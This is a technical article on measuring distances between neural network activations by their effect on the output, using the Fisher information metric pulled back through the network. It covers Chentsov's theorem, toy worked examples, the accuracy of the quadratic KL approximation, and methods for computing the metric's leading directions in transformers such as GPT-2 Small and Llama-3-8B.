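# Measuring distance between neural network activations by their effect on the output

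## Why ordinary distance between activations can mislead

An output-based metric measures the distance between two internal states of a neural network by how much the network's output differs between them. Researchers who study the internals of networks more often use Euclidean distance, which treats each state as a point in space and measures the straight-line distance between points. They use it to judge whether two states are similar and to look for the smallest edit that will change a model's behaviour. This can mislead them, because two states can be far apart and still produce the same prediction, or close together and produce different ones.

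A network is a chain of layers, each of which takes a vector and returns another. The vector at a given layer for a given input is called an activation. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token from the earlier ones. A transformer keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and each layer takes this vector as input and adds its result to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get a score for each token, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum, giving positive probabilities that sum to one.

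The Jacobian of a map is the matrix of its first derivatives. Multiplying it by a small change in an activation gives, to first order, the resulting change in the map's output. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a probability distribution q is from a distribution p. It is the sum over all tokens of p · log(p/q), in nats when the logarithm is natural. It equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, and swapping p and q generally changes its value.

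### One network, two sets of distances

Consider a hidden layer with two numbers, x and y, from which the next layer computes a single score, 2x + y. If we divide x by three and multiply y by three, we can keep every score the same by changing the next layer's weights from (2, 1) to (6, 1/3), because 6 · (x/3) + (1/3) · 3y = 2x + y. Nobody could tell the two networks apart from their inputs and outputs alone.

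| State | Activation in the first network | Activation in the second network | Score in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Q | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 6 |
| R | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | 1 |

In the first network, P is 1 away from R and 3 away from Q. In the second network these distances are swapped, so P's nearest neighbour is now Q, the state whose score differs most from P's. Angles also change. The arrows (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at a right angle in the first network, but the corresponding arrows in the second are about 167 degrees apart. Distance can mislead even within the first network, where the activations (0, 0) and (10, −20) are more than 22 units apart but both give a score of 0.

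*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) proves in general that a network's behaviour alone does not determine a Euclidean geometry in a hidden layer. Let h be the part of a network up to some hidden layer and g the part from there to the output. For any invertible matrix A, a network that computes Ah, then applies A⁻¹ and then g, computes the same function as the original. If the rows of a matrix Z hold a sample of activations, the table of their inner products changes from ZZᵀ to ZAᵀAZᵀ. Distances keep their proportions only if A's effect on those activations is limited to rotation, reflection and uniform scaling.

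Euclidean distance could still be useful in practice, because training settles on one particular set of coordinates and that set might happen to be a good one. The proposition does not exclude this. It requires only that the altered network compute the same function, so a standard architecture might be unable to express that network, or training might never find it. The usefulness of Euclidean distance therefore has to be checked in each model. Picozzi accordingly treats any resemblance between the activation geometries of different models as an empirical property of training.

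He also tested the argument numerically on 21 pairs of language models, stretching their activations at nine strengths, with three random seeds, and undoing the stretch downstream. Agreement between the models' output distributions stayed constant to machine precision, while three activation-based similarity measures degraded. The constant agreement follows from algebra. The degradation matters more in practice, because researchers use measures of this kind to argue that two networks represent things alike.

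The problem also arises in other kinds of models and with nonlinear changes. In *Pulling back information geometry*, Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues (2021) describe it for generative models, which produce data such as images from a short internal code. If you scramble the codes with any smooth invertible function and have the generator unscramble them first, you get an equally good model of the data. They conclude that it is improper to treat the space of codes as Euclidean.

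### Metrics and pullbacks

Euclidean distance comes from one of many possible inner products. An inner product takes two vectors u and v and returns the number uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. The length of u is the square root of uᵀMu, and two vectors are perpendicular when their inner product is zero. When M is the identity matrix, this is ordinary Euclidean geometry. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (Dowty, 2017) informally defines a Riemannian metric as an inner product at each point of a space that varies smoothly from point to point.

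Given a map from activations to outputs and a metric on the outputs, the pullback metric defines the length of a small activation step δ as the length of Jδ, where J is the map's Jacobian and Jδ is the resulting change in the output, to first order. If the output metric is ordinary Euclidean distance, the squared length is (Jδ)ᵀ(Jδ) = δᵀ(JᵀJ)δ, so the pullback metric has the matrix JᵀJ.

In the two-number example, J is the row (2, 1), and a step (a, b) has squared length (2a + b)². The step from P to Q has squared length 36. In the second network, J is (6, 1/3) and the same step is (1, 0), so its squared length is again 36. The step (1, −2) has length zero in the first network because it does not change the score. Such a step is called a null direction. A Riemannian metric in the strict sense has no null directions, so Zhang (2025), in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*,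 calls a pullback that has them a degenerate metric tensor.

The matrix JᵀJ still depends on the coordinates, even though the length of a given step is the same in both networks. Its largest eigenvalue, which is the biggest squared output change that a step of Euclidean length one can cause, is 5 in the first network and about 36.1 in the second. Any ranking of directions by strength has the same dependence, because it compares steps of equal Euclidean length. Zhang recommends rescaling the activations before comparing such eigenvalues, so that the activations' components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The number of null directions is the same in every set of coordinates.

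### Why a gradient is not yet a direction

A linear probe is a list of weights q fitted so that q · h indicates a property of the activation h, such as whether it came from a sentence with a positive tone. The dot product of a score's gradient with a small change in h approximates the change in the score. Both take a displacement and return a number. Such an object is called a covector, and it differs in kind from a displacement even when both are lists of the same length.

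A covector relates to a displacement as a price list relates to a basket of goods. The price list converts the quantities in the basket into a sum of money, but adding a price to a quantity is meaningless. If a shop switches from kilograms to grams, the numbers for the quantities become a thousand times larger and the prices per unit a thousand times smaller. Covectors and displacements also change in opposite ways when the coordinates change.

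In the first toy network, the gradient of the score is (2, 1), and adding it to an activation moves the state by (2, 1). In the second network, the gradient is (6, 1/3), and adding it to an activation is equivalent to a move of (18, 1/9) in the original coordinates, which is almost entirely along x. Stepping along the gradient is therefore a different intervention in each network, even though both compute the same function.

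A metric removes the ambiguity. If its matrix is M, the covector q corresponds to the displacement M⁻¹q, which is the same physical change in every coordinate system as long as M changes along with the coordinates. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to activation steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to shift its behaviour. Stepping along q itself amounts to choosing M = identity, though researchers seldom say so. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call adding a probe to an activation a "type mismatch".

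Not every steering vector has this fault. As Park and colleagues also note, one can average the differences in activations between pairs of inputs that differ in a single concept, such as "he is the" and "she is the". That average is already a displacement, but judging whether it is the smallest one with the desired effect still requires a metric.

### Chentsov's theorem

Measuring at the output still requires choosing a distance between outputs. The reparameterisation argument does not determine this choice, because any metric on the outputs, good or bad, would pull back consistently to the hidden layer. Picozzi therefore separates the question of which output metric to use from the question of whether to measure at the output.

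Distance between logits is unsuitable because adding 100 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Euclidean distance between the probabilities avoids that problem, but it treats a move from 0.5 to 0.5001 as equal to a move from 0.001 to 0.0011, although the probability rises by 0.02% in the first case and 10% in the second. The Fisher–Rao metric, also called the Fisher information metric, accounts for this by dividing each token's squared change by its probability. If a small change alters the probability pₐ of each token a by uₐ, its squared length is the sum over tokens of uₐ²/pₐ. For a choice between two tokens, the move near 0.001 has about 250 times the squared length of the move near 0.5. When the change is small, half the squared length approximates the KL divergence between the old and new distributions.

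In Dowty's statement of Chentsov's original theorem, the Fisher–Rao metric is the only metric, up to a constant factor, that assigns the same lengths when any sufficient statistic replaces the data. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps all the data's information about which distribution produced them.

Suppose the token "cat" is replaced by two tokens, "cat₁" and "cat₂", and a fair coin chooses between them whenever the model would have produced "cat". The coin carries no information about the context, so no distance between predictions should change. If "cat" had probability p and a small step changed it by u, it contributed u²/p to the Fisher–Rao squared length. After the split, each token has probability p/2 and changes by u/2, so each contributes (u/2)²/(p/2), and the two contributions again sum to u²/p. The contribution to the squared Euclidean length, however, falls from u²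 to u²/2.

The proof that only Fisher–Rao passes uses the same kind of split. Picozzi's sketch starts with equally likely tokens, where requiring that relabelling them change nothing leaves one free constant for each vocabulary size. Splitting each token into equal parts relates these constants to one another and extends the formula to every distribution with rational probabilities. Continuity then extends it to all other distributions.

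The conditions of the theorem suit language models well. The original version covered only finite sets of outcomes, and a vocabulary is finite. *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) adds that Chentsov defined the metric only for strictly positive distributions, and softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Dowty points out that the older theorems assume a metric on a whole collection of models at once, so an individual model might have some other natural metric of its own. He rules this out for exponential families, which include softmax distributions, but he has to add a requirement about how the metric behaves under repeated independent sampling.

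The theorem does not settle which output a researcher should care about. The usual choice is the distribution over the next token, but an activation can matter for more than that. Zhang defines an "information surplus" as the information that a final activation holds about later tokens beyond what it holds about the next one. Some methods for speeding up text generation depend on this surplus, which a metric on next-token probabilities does not measure. A researcher may also want less than the full distribution, such as the balance between "yes" and "no" with every other token merged into a third class. Merging outcomes is legitimate, but it can discard information, and lengths shrink when it does. *Information Geometry for the Working Information Theorist* (2023) gives an inequality showing that merging never increases lengths.

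The distance between output distributions also ignores what tokens mean. Relabelling the tokens doesn't change it, so a shift of probability from "Paris" to "Tokyo" counts as much as an equal shift from "Paris" to "because", provided the starting probabilities match. Picozzi acknowledges this limit when discussing analogies such as capital cities, where probability moves between separate sets of tokens. He writes that describing this movement requires a second distance, defined on the tokens themselves.

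### From natural gradients to language models

Wang and colleagues trace the Fisher metric to Rao in 1945 and its use in machine learning to Amari's natural gradient of 1998. Ordinary gradient descent subtracts the gradient of the training error from a network's weights, which mixes covectors with displacements as described above. The natural gradient method first uses the Fisher metric to convert the gradient into a displacement. The size of an update then depends on how far it moves the model's predicted distribution rather than how far it moves the weights.

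Pullbacks came into the study of internal representations through generative models. *Latent Space Oddity* (Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg, 2017) studied variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a short latent code and use a generator to turn the code back into an image. Its opening example has three codes for handwritten digits. Two look close together but lie on opposite sides of the border between 0s and 1s, while the third is far from the border and looks distant from both. When distance is measured through the generator, the third code is closer to the border code of its own class than to the one of the other class.

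They then grouped the codes of three digits at a time with k-means, a standard clustering method, under each distance. The F-measure, a score for how well the clusters match the true digits, rose from 77.6% to 94.3% for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and from 64.9% to 81.1% for 5, 6 and 9. Some of the gain may be due to how they estimated the generator's uncertainty, which their metric also counts. Standard networks estimated it poorly, so they built one that makes it large wherever data are absent, which increases distances across the empty gaps between clusters.

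Other evidence from the same year was more favorable to Euclidean distance. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) reports surprisingly little curvature in autoencoders trained on photographs of faces and house numbers, so straight lines between codes were close to the shortest paths. The experiments covered one type of network and two sets of images. How badly Euclidean distance misleads evidently depends on the network and the data.

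Both of those studies pulled back ordinary distance between images, which makes little sense when the output is a choice among discrete symbols. In 2021 Arvanitidis and colleagues replaced it with the Fisher–Rao metric on the generator's output distributions, which extended the method to almost any kind of output, including categories. For categories, taking the square root of every probability places each distribution on a sphere, and the Fisher–Rao distance between two distributions is proportional to the angle between their points. A language model's output is a distribution over categories, so the same method applies directly.

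This approach was applied to language-model activations in 2025 and 2026. Zhang pulled the Fisher–Rao metric back through the last step of the model, from the token probabilities to the final activation, and described the mathematical tools as well established. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar construction, arguing that the Euclidean metric ignores the structure imposed by the model's output distribution. Park and colleagues also studied the softmax step and used the geometry to develop a steering method.

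But steering usually takes place many layers earlier, where the metric also depends on the Jacobian J of all the remaining layers. Wang and colleagues derived this metric, G = JᵀHJ, where H is the Fisher matrix of the output, and used it to choose interventions. Picozzi used the same matrix to predict how far a small change in an activation would move the output, and to choose interventions that reach a set goal with as little disturbance as possible. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) applies the matrix to the residual stream to find which perturbations affect the prediction and to estimate which input tokens matter most. Its stated aim is only to test whether this local geometry is measurable and useful, and it does not claim that a Fisher-based rule beats every alternative.

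## Turning KL divergence into a metric on activations

The metric G = JᵀHJ comes from a Taylor expansion of KL divergence. When an activation moves by a small step, the KL divergence from the model's old prediction to its new one grows roughly with the square of the step, and G holds the coefficients of this quadratic term. The derivation starts at the final activation, which is followed only by the unembedding matrix and softmax, and then extends the result to an earlier layer.

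A model with three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", is small enough to check by hand. Its final activation z has two numbers. The unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "yes", (0, 1) for "no" and (0, 0) for "maybe", so the three logits are z₁, z₂ and 0. At z = (ln 2, 0), the exponentials of the logits are 2, 1 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

### The output Fisher matrix

Let wₐ be the unembedding row of token a and pₐ its probability. Softmax makes the log-probability of a token equal to wₐ · z − N(z), where N(z) is the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated logits. If z moves by Δ, the log-probability of token a falls by N(z + Δ) − N(z) − wₐ · Δ. The KL divergence from the old prediction to the new one is the average of this fall over the old probabilities:

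KL = N(z + Δ) − N(z) − w̄ · Δ

Here w̄ is the average unembedding row, weighted by the old probabilities. In the example, w̄ is (0.5, 0.25). The equation is exact for steps of any size, and an expression of this form is a Bregman divergence.

Differentiating the logarithm shows that the slope of N at z is w̄, so N rises by w̄ · Δ to first order. The last term of the equation cancels this rise. The two must cancel because KL divergence is never negative and is zero when Δ is zero, so it has a minimum there, and a smooth function has zero slope at a minimum. The probabilities do change to first order. If z₁ rises by 0.1, for example, the probability of "yes" goes from 0.5 to about 0.525. But KL divergence depends on the square of such changes, so doubling a small step quadruples the divergence.

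What remains is the second-order term, ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of N. Wang and colleagues show that H is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows when tokens occur with the model's current probabilities:

H = Σ pₐwₐwₐᵀ − w̄w̄ᵀ

In the example, the sum has 0.5 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The product w̄w̄ᵀ has rows (0.25, 0.125) and (0.125, 0.0625). Subtracting this product from the sum gives H, with rows (0.25, −0.125) and (−0.125, 0.1875).

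The step Δ changes the logit of each token a by wₐ · Δ. Because H is a covariance matrix, ΔᵀHΔ is the variance of these changes across tokens, weighted by probability. The KL divergence caused by a small step is approximately half this variance. For example, the step (0.1, 0) raises the logit of "yes" by 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged. Since "yes" has probability one half, the variance is 0.5 · 0.5 · 0.01 = 0.0025, and the KL divergence is about 0.00125 nats. A variance cannot be negative, so H is positive semi-definite. The variance is zero only when every logit changes by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged.

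*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* derives the same matrix without expanding KL divergence. It starts from the definition of Fisher information, which multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by its transpose and averages the results. For softmax, that gradient is wₐ − w̄, so the average is H = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, where W is the unembedding matrix and diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of token probabilities.

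The Fisher–Rao formula from the previous section also gives 0.0025. It divides each token's squared change in probability by the token's probability, then sums over the tokens. To first order, the step (0.1, 0) changes the three probabilities by 0.025, −0.0125 and −0.0125, so the three terms are 0.00125, 0.000625 and 0.000625.

### Carrying the matrix back to an earlier layer

Now let h be an activation at an earlier layer. A step δ in h moves the final activation by Jδ, plus a correction of order δ² because the intervening layers are curved. Putting Jδ in place of Δ gives

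KL ≈ ½(Jδ)ᵀH(Jδ) = ½δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

The order-δ² correction has no second-order effect on KL divergence for the same reason that the first-order term vanished, which is that KL divergence has zero slope at zero. A nonzero slope would multiply the correction and add a second-order term. Because the slope is zero, the curvature of the layers first matters at third order, and G requires only first derivatives of the network. G is positive semi-definite because δᵀGδ is the variance of the logit changes Jδ.

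Suppose the earlier layer of the example has three numbers and J has rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). The layers in between leave the first number unchanged, double the second and discard the third. The upper-left block of G then has rows (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.75), and every other entry is zero. For a step of 0.1 along the first axis, the formula gives a KL divergence of ½ · 0.25 · 0.01 = 0.00125 nats, and the exact value is 0.0012495. For the same step along the second axis, the formula gives 0.00375 nats. The third axis is a null direction, so a step along it produces no divergence.

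The negative entries mean that the first two axes interact. Moving 0.1 along both axes gives 0.0025, while moving 0.1 up the first and 0.1 down the second gives 0.0075. Both steps have the same Euclidean length, but the first raises the logits of "yes" and "no" together, which partly preserves the balance between them, while the second pushes them apart.

One can also compute G one layer at a time. Wang and colleagues prove that if A is the Jacobian of a single layer, the metric before that layer is AᵀG′A, where G′ is the metric after it. In all these formulas, the rest of the context is fixed and the output is a single next-token distribution, so G does not include an activation's effect on predictions at later positions.

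### The Gauss–Newton matrix

G was already known in optimisation. Training methods that use curvature need the second derivatives of the loss, which for a language model is the negative log-probability of the actual next token. If that token is y, the loss is N(z) − w_y · z. Only the second term depends on y, and it is linear in z, so the second derivatives with respect to z are H for every y.

The chain rule splits the second derivative of the loss with respect to the earlier activation h into two terms. The first is JᵀHJ, and the second multiplies the gradient of the loss at z by the second derivatives of the intervening layers. The generalised Gauss–Newton matrix keeps only JᵀHJ, so it equals G for every possible next token, as Wang and colleagues point out. Optimisers normally compute this matrix for a network's weights, but here we compute it for the activation, so it has one row and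 one column for each number in h.

The dropped part can be large for a particular next token, but it averages to zero when the next token is drawn from the model's own predictions. The slope of the loss at z is w̄ − w_y, which in the example is (−0.5, 0.25) for "yes", (0.5, −0.75) for "no" and (0.5, 0.25) for "maybe". Weighted by the tokens' probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, these slopes sum to zero. G is therefore the average curvature of the loss when next tokens are drawn from the model's predictions.

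The KL divergence from the old prediction to the new one is the amount a step would add to the model's average loss if the next token came from the original model's distribution.

### Which output distances lead to the same metric

The derivation used the KL divergence from the old prediction to the new one, but there are other ways to compare two predictions. One is the KL divergence in the opposite direction. Another is the Fisher–Rao distance, which Picozzi computes for two distributions p and q as 2 arccos Σ√(pₐqₐ). Zhang defines the squared Hellinger distance as 1 − Σ√(pₐqₐ), which is half the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. The Euclidean distance between the probabilities or between the logits is also an option.

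The table shows each measure applied to the example. The last column gives the squared length of a small step along the second axis divided by that of an equal step along the first.

| Measure of output change | Step of 0.1, first axis | Step of 3, first axis | Second axis relative to first, small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula ½δᵀGδ | 0.00125 | 1.125 | 3 |
| KL, old to new | 0.00125 | 0.855 | 3 |
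| KL, new to old | 0.00125 | 0.502 | 3 |
| Half the squared Fisher–Rao distance | 0.00125 | 0.640 | 3 |
| Four times the squared Hellinger distance | 0.00125 | 0.623 | 3 |
| Squared distance between probabilities | 0.00094 | 0.307 | 2.33 |
| Squared distance between logits | 0.01 | 9 | 4 |

For small steps, KL in either direction, Fisher–Rao and Hellinger agree up to a constant factor. The two Euclidean distances don't match them even after rescaling, because multiplying a measure by a constant doesn't change the ratio between its values for steps in two different directions.

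The constant factor does not affect which direction changes the output least, which directions are perpendicular, or the ratio between the effects of two steps. It does affect fixed thresholds, so a researcher who discards directions below a certain strength has to rescale the cutoff when switching from KL divergence to squared Hellinger distance.

For large steps the choice matters more. As the step along the first axis grows, "yes" becomes nearly certain. KL from old to new then increases without limit, because the old prediction gave half its probability to tokens that now have almost none. KL from new to old levels off at ln 2, or about 0.693, because the old prediction already gave "yes" a probability of one half. Squared Hellinger distance never exceeds 1. Zhang also bounds the squared Hellinger distance by half the KL divergence at any step size. A small KL therefore guarantees a small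 Hellinger distance, but the reverse fails when one prediction gives almost no probability to something that is far more likely under the other.

KL from old to new has the advantage of matching how language models learn. Minimising the next-token loss is equivalent to minimising the average KL divergence from the data's distribution to the model's, a standard result that Zhang restates. Wang and colleagues and Picozzi both use the old-to-new direction in the formula for how much a step changes the output.

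### Why logit distance gives rare tokens too much weight

Euclidean distance between logits pulls back to the matrix JᵀWᵀWJ, which counts every token equally, however unlikely it is. Probabilities do not appear in this matrix, though they may have indirectly influenced the weights.

If the final activation in the example moves to (ln 2, −12.7), the probability of "yes" is about two thirds and the probability of "no" is about one in a million. Raising the logit of "yes" by 1 then produces a KL divergence of about 0.097 nats. Raising the logit of "no" by 1 covers the same logit distance but produces about 0.0000007 nats, more than 100,000 times less.

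The problem grows with the vocabulary. If 10,000 rare tokens share a total probability of 0.001 and a step raises each of their logits by 0.1, the logit distance is 10, the square root of 10,000 squared changes of 0.01. The KL divergence is about 0.000005 nats. Raising the logit of a single token with probability 0.5 by 1 gives a logit distance of 1 and a KL divergence of 0.12 nats. The change to the rare tokens is therefore ten times larger in logit distance, although its effect on the prediction, measured by KL divergence, is about 23,000 times smaller. Subtracting the average logit first removes shifts common to the whole vocabulary, but every token still has equal weight.

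That equal weight can be useful for comparing models' internal representations. Picozzi cites theoretical work on whether two models with similar predictions must also have similar internal representations. This work found limits to what a small KL divergence can guarantee, as well as sufficient conditions based on logit distance. The logits of rare tokens may reveal something about a model's internal state even when they hardly affect its predictions.

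Among distances between probabilities, the choice can matter less. Picozzi measured how much different models agree on which pairs of contexts lead to similar predictions. The average rank correlation between models was 0.952 with Fisher–Rao distance, 0.947 with Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL), 0.935 with total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), and 0.892 with Euclidean distance between probabilities. These results compare whole contexts, whose predictions can be far apart, so they do not show that the four measures would rank small steps in an activation equally well.

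### How accurate the formula is

The formula treats the variance of the logit changes as fixed at its starting value. In the example, this makes it overestimate the KL divergence for a step of 3 along the first axis, giving 1.125 nats when the exact value is 0.855. By the end of the step, "yes" has a probability of about 0.953, and further changes to its logit have little effect on the output. The weight of such changes in H falls from 0.25 to about 0.045 over the step. For a step of 1, the formula gives 0.125 nats and the exact value is 0.120, an error of about 4%.

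The formula can also underestimate the KL divergence, and by much more. At the activation (ln 2, −12.7), where "no" is nearly impossible, the formula gives about 0.0001 nats for raising the logit of "no" by 15. The exact KL divergence is 1.46 nats, because this step raises the probability of "no" to about 77%. H gives little weight to a token that is currently unlikely, even if a longer step in the same direction would make it likely. Anyone looking for behaviour that a model rarely shows should therefore measure the exact KL divergence as well.

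Even for short steps, KL divergence differs between moving forwards and backwards, which the formula does not capture. From the original activation, a step of +0.1 along the second axis of the earlier layer gives a KL divergence of 0.00387 nats and a step of −0.1 gives 0.00362, while the formula gives 0.00375 for both. Picozzi derives the third-order term that causes this difference. It has two parts. One depends on how skewed the logit changes are across tokens. This part is zero along the first axis of the example because "yes" has a probability of exactly one half, but not along the second, because "no" has a probability of one quarter. The other part comes from the curvature of the layers between the activation and the output, and it is zero here because those layers are linear.

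In a real network, the curvature part can be large. Picozzi computed both parts for four prompts in a model with 410 million parameters and compared them with a direct numerical estimate of the third-order effect. The mean absolute error was 0.345 with skewness alone and fell to 0.0176 when the curvature of the layers was added.

Wang and colleagues derive a radius within which the formula is guaranteed to be accurate. If m is the smallest eigenvalue of G among the directions in use, and the third-order error is at most C times the cube of the step's length, then the error stays below a fraction r of the formula's value for steps shorter than rm/(2C). That error bound must hold over the whole range of steps considered. Because the radius is proportional to m, a single direction with almost no effect on the output can make it tiny.

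The guarantee is stricter than many uses require. The same researchers built synthetic softmax models of three sizes, in which they could compute the exact best direction for a given change in a concept. Typical steps in these models exceeded the guaranteed radius by factors of 82 to 1,183. Yet the median cosine between the direction chosen with G and the exact best direction was at least 0.997 in every size, where 1 means the directions are identical. The formula can pick a good direction even when the step is too large to guarantee its estimate of the effect on the output. The models were small and artificial and the concept changes were modest, so the result shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in language models.

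In his September 2026 preprint, Picozzi tested how accurately ½δᵀGδ predicts the KL divergence caused by changing a language model's activations by δ. He perturbed activations a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through 11 models from six families, with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, giving 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt. For each combination, he calculated the prediction before making the change, without fitting any scale factor, and then measured the actual KL divergence. The ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

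Calculus guarantees that the formula holds for small enough steps. The test adds evidence that one can compute G correctly through many layers of a real model, and that some steps are small enough for the formula to hold but large enough to measure reliably. Picozzi deliberately plotted local steps, which he describes as the "coarsest resolved local steps", so they do not show that the formula stays accurate for the larger steps that steering often needs. In real models, the formula becomes less accurate as steps grow. Even among the plotted steps, the worst prediction was too low, and the measured change was 22% above it.

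## Computing the metric and its strongest directions in a transformer

An activation holds 768 numbers in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3-8B. The matrix G fits easily in memory for either model, but the Jacobian J takes a lot of computation. Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients during training, yields only one row or column of J per pass through the network, so computing J for a single activation in Llama-3-8B would take 4,096 passes. For models this large, researchers multiply vectors by G without computing all of J or G. These products are enough to find G's strongest directions and to solve equations that contain G.

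### Choosing the activation and the predictions

A researcher first picks a layer and a token position, which together determine the activation h, and then chooses which predictions to include when measuring the effect of changing h. There can be several to choose from because each layer has an attention step, which passes information from earlier token positions to later ones. A change to h can therefore affect the prediction at its own position and, through attention in the layers above, the predictions at all later positions, but not those at earlier positions.

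Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and a researcher changes an activation at "France". The model predicts the word after "France" at that position, but it predicts "Paris" at "is". A metric based only on the prediction at "France" could therefore assign a small distance to a change that turns "Paris" into "Rome".

A whole-sequence metric adds up the effects. Let Jₛ be the Jacobian from h to the final activation at position s, and let Hₛ be the output Fisher matrix there. For a fixed continuation of the text, the matrix is

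G_seq = Σ JₛᵀHₛJₛ

where the sum runs over h's own position and every later one. If the model has yet to write the continuation, the chain rule for KL divergence gives the right average. The divergence between two distributions over whole continuations equals the expected sum of the next-token divergences, when the original model generates the continuations. Averaging G_seq over such continuations therefore gives the metric on the whole output.

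In the earlier three-token example, the layers after h discard its third number, so the third axis is a null direction. Suppose attention at the next position copies that number into the first coordinate of that position's final activation, where the probabilities are again 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A step of 0.1 along the third axis still causes no divergence at the first position, but it causes about 0.00125 nats at the next. Since no term in the sum can be negative, a direction is null for the sequence only if it is null at every position. The two metrics agree at the final activation because no attention remains to carry a change to other positions.

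Wang et al. and Picozzi both build G from a single next-token distribution. In one experiment, Picozzi measured disturbance along whole continuations, but chose the interventions using metrics computed at the end of each prompt, so the experiment does not compare a sequence metric with a next-token metric. For a fixed continuation, a sequence metric needs no more passes than a next-token metric, because a transformer processes all positions together. But it needs an Hₛ at every position, and averaging over generated continuations repeats the computation for each one.

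### Multiplying by G without building it

Since G = JᵀHJ, one can compute Gv in three stages, starting from the right.

Forward-mode automatic differentiation gives Jv in one pass, but it conflicts with the optimised attention and normalisation code that large models use. Wang and colleagues instead used two forward passes, running the remaining layers at h + εv and h − εv, with ε = 0.0001, and dividing the difference between the outputs by 2ε. A larger ε adds more error from the network's curvature, while a smaller one magnifies rounding errors. Wang and colleagues report that repeated runs agree to machine precision, which rules out random noise but not a rounding error that is the same every time.

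The next stage applies H = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W to Jv. This doesn't require building the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, which would have ten billion entries for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Multiplying Jv by W gives the change in each token's logit. The next steps are to subtract the probability-weighted average of these changes from each one, multiply each result by its token's probability, and multiply the resulting vector by Wᵀ. For the step (0.1, 0) in the three-token example, subtracting the average of 0.05 and multiplying by the probabilities gives the same probability changes as before, 0.025, −0.0125 and −0.0125. Multiplying these by Wᵀ gives (0.025, −0.0125), which is H times the step.

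Picozzi's exact version uses the whole vocabulary in this way. Keeping only the most likely tokens and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one takes less computation. Wang and colleagues kept 1,000 tokens for their larger models and 5,000 for GPT-2 Small, and they state that 1,000 account for almost all of the Fisher matrix's weight. This shortcut suits their contexts, because they selected ones in which the three most likely tokens were all forms of the verbs under study and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. In the contexts Picozzi used for his spectra, the 512 most likely tokens had 90% of the probability on average, and the top 1,024 had less than 99% in 94% of the contexts.

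The last stage multiplies by Jᵀ. If f maps h to the final activation, Jᵀu is the gradient of u · f(h) with respect to h, so backpropagation computes it in one backward pass.

### Extracting the leading eigenvectors

An eigenvector of G is a direction that G only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. The formula gives a KL divergence of half the eigenvalue for a step of length one along the eigenvector, so sorting eigenvectors by eigenvalue ranks them by their effect on the prediction. Multiplying almost any vector by G repeatedly turns it towards the strongest direction, because each multiplication stretches the vector's component in that direction the most.

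Randomised methods apply the same idea to many vectors at once. Wang and colleagues multiply 70 random vectors by G and construct perpendicular axes for the space the results span. They multiply each axis by G again, which gives a 70 × 70 matrix describing G within that space. They find the eigenvectors of this small matrix with a standard routine and keep the top 50. The 20 extra vectors reduce the chance of missing a strong direction.

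This computation takes 140 products with G, which require 280 forward and 140 backward passes through the remaining layers. Wang and colleagues' estimate of roughly 280 forward-pass equivalents leaves out the backward passes. The total of 420 passes is about a tenth of the 4,096 needed to compute all of J.

Their steering procedure takes 30 steps, and in principle G changes after each one. For GPT-2 Small they recomputed it every time. For the 8B models they computed J's part once and updated only H and the gradient of the steering target. Recomputing J at each step took about 30 times as much computation and gave less accurate results. They attribute the lower accuracy to errors from re-estimating J.

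| | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in an activation | 768 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Computation of J | In full, at every step | 50 directions, once | 50 directions, once |
| Tokens kept in H | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| GPU memory | 16 GB | 80 GB (at least 48) | 80 GB (at least 48) |
| GPU-hours for the experiment | 31.4 | 10.8 | 30.8 |
| Cases (one context at one layer) | 600 | 450 | 900 |
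| GPU-minutes per case | 3.1 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The smallest model took the most time per case, probably because its runs repeated the full computation. The times are for complete steering runs on two types of GPU, so they only roughly indicate how long the metric itself takes to compute.

Picozzi also describes a method that needs no forward derivatives. It restricts the vocabulary to a set of likely tokens and writes H as BBᵀ, where B has one column per token. Then G = MMᵀ with M = JᵀB, and computing M takes one backward pass per token. On his hardware, he could run full calculations on the GPU for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

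### Singular vectors of the Jacobian

Another way to rank directions is to take the singular value decomposition of J alone, J = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V, the right singular vectors, are perpendicular directions at the earlier layer, and the columns of U, the left singular vectors, are perpendicular directions at the later layer. The matrix Σ is diagonal and contains the nonnegative singular values. A step of length one along the k-th right singular vector moves the later activation by the k-th singular value along the k-th left singular vector.

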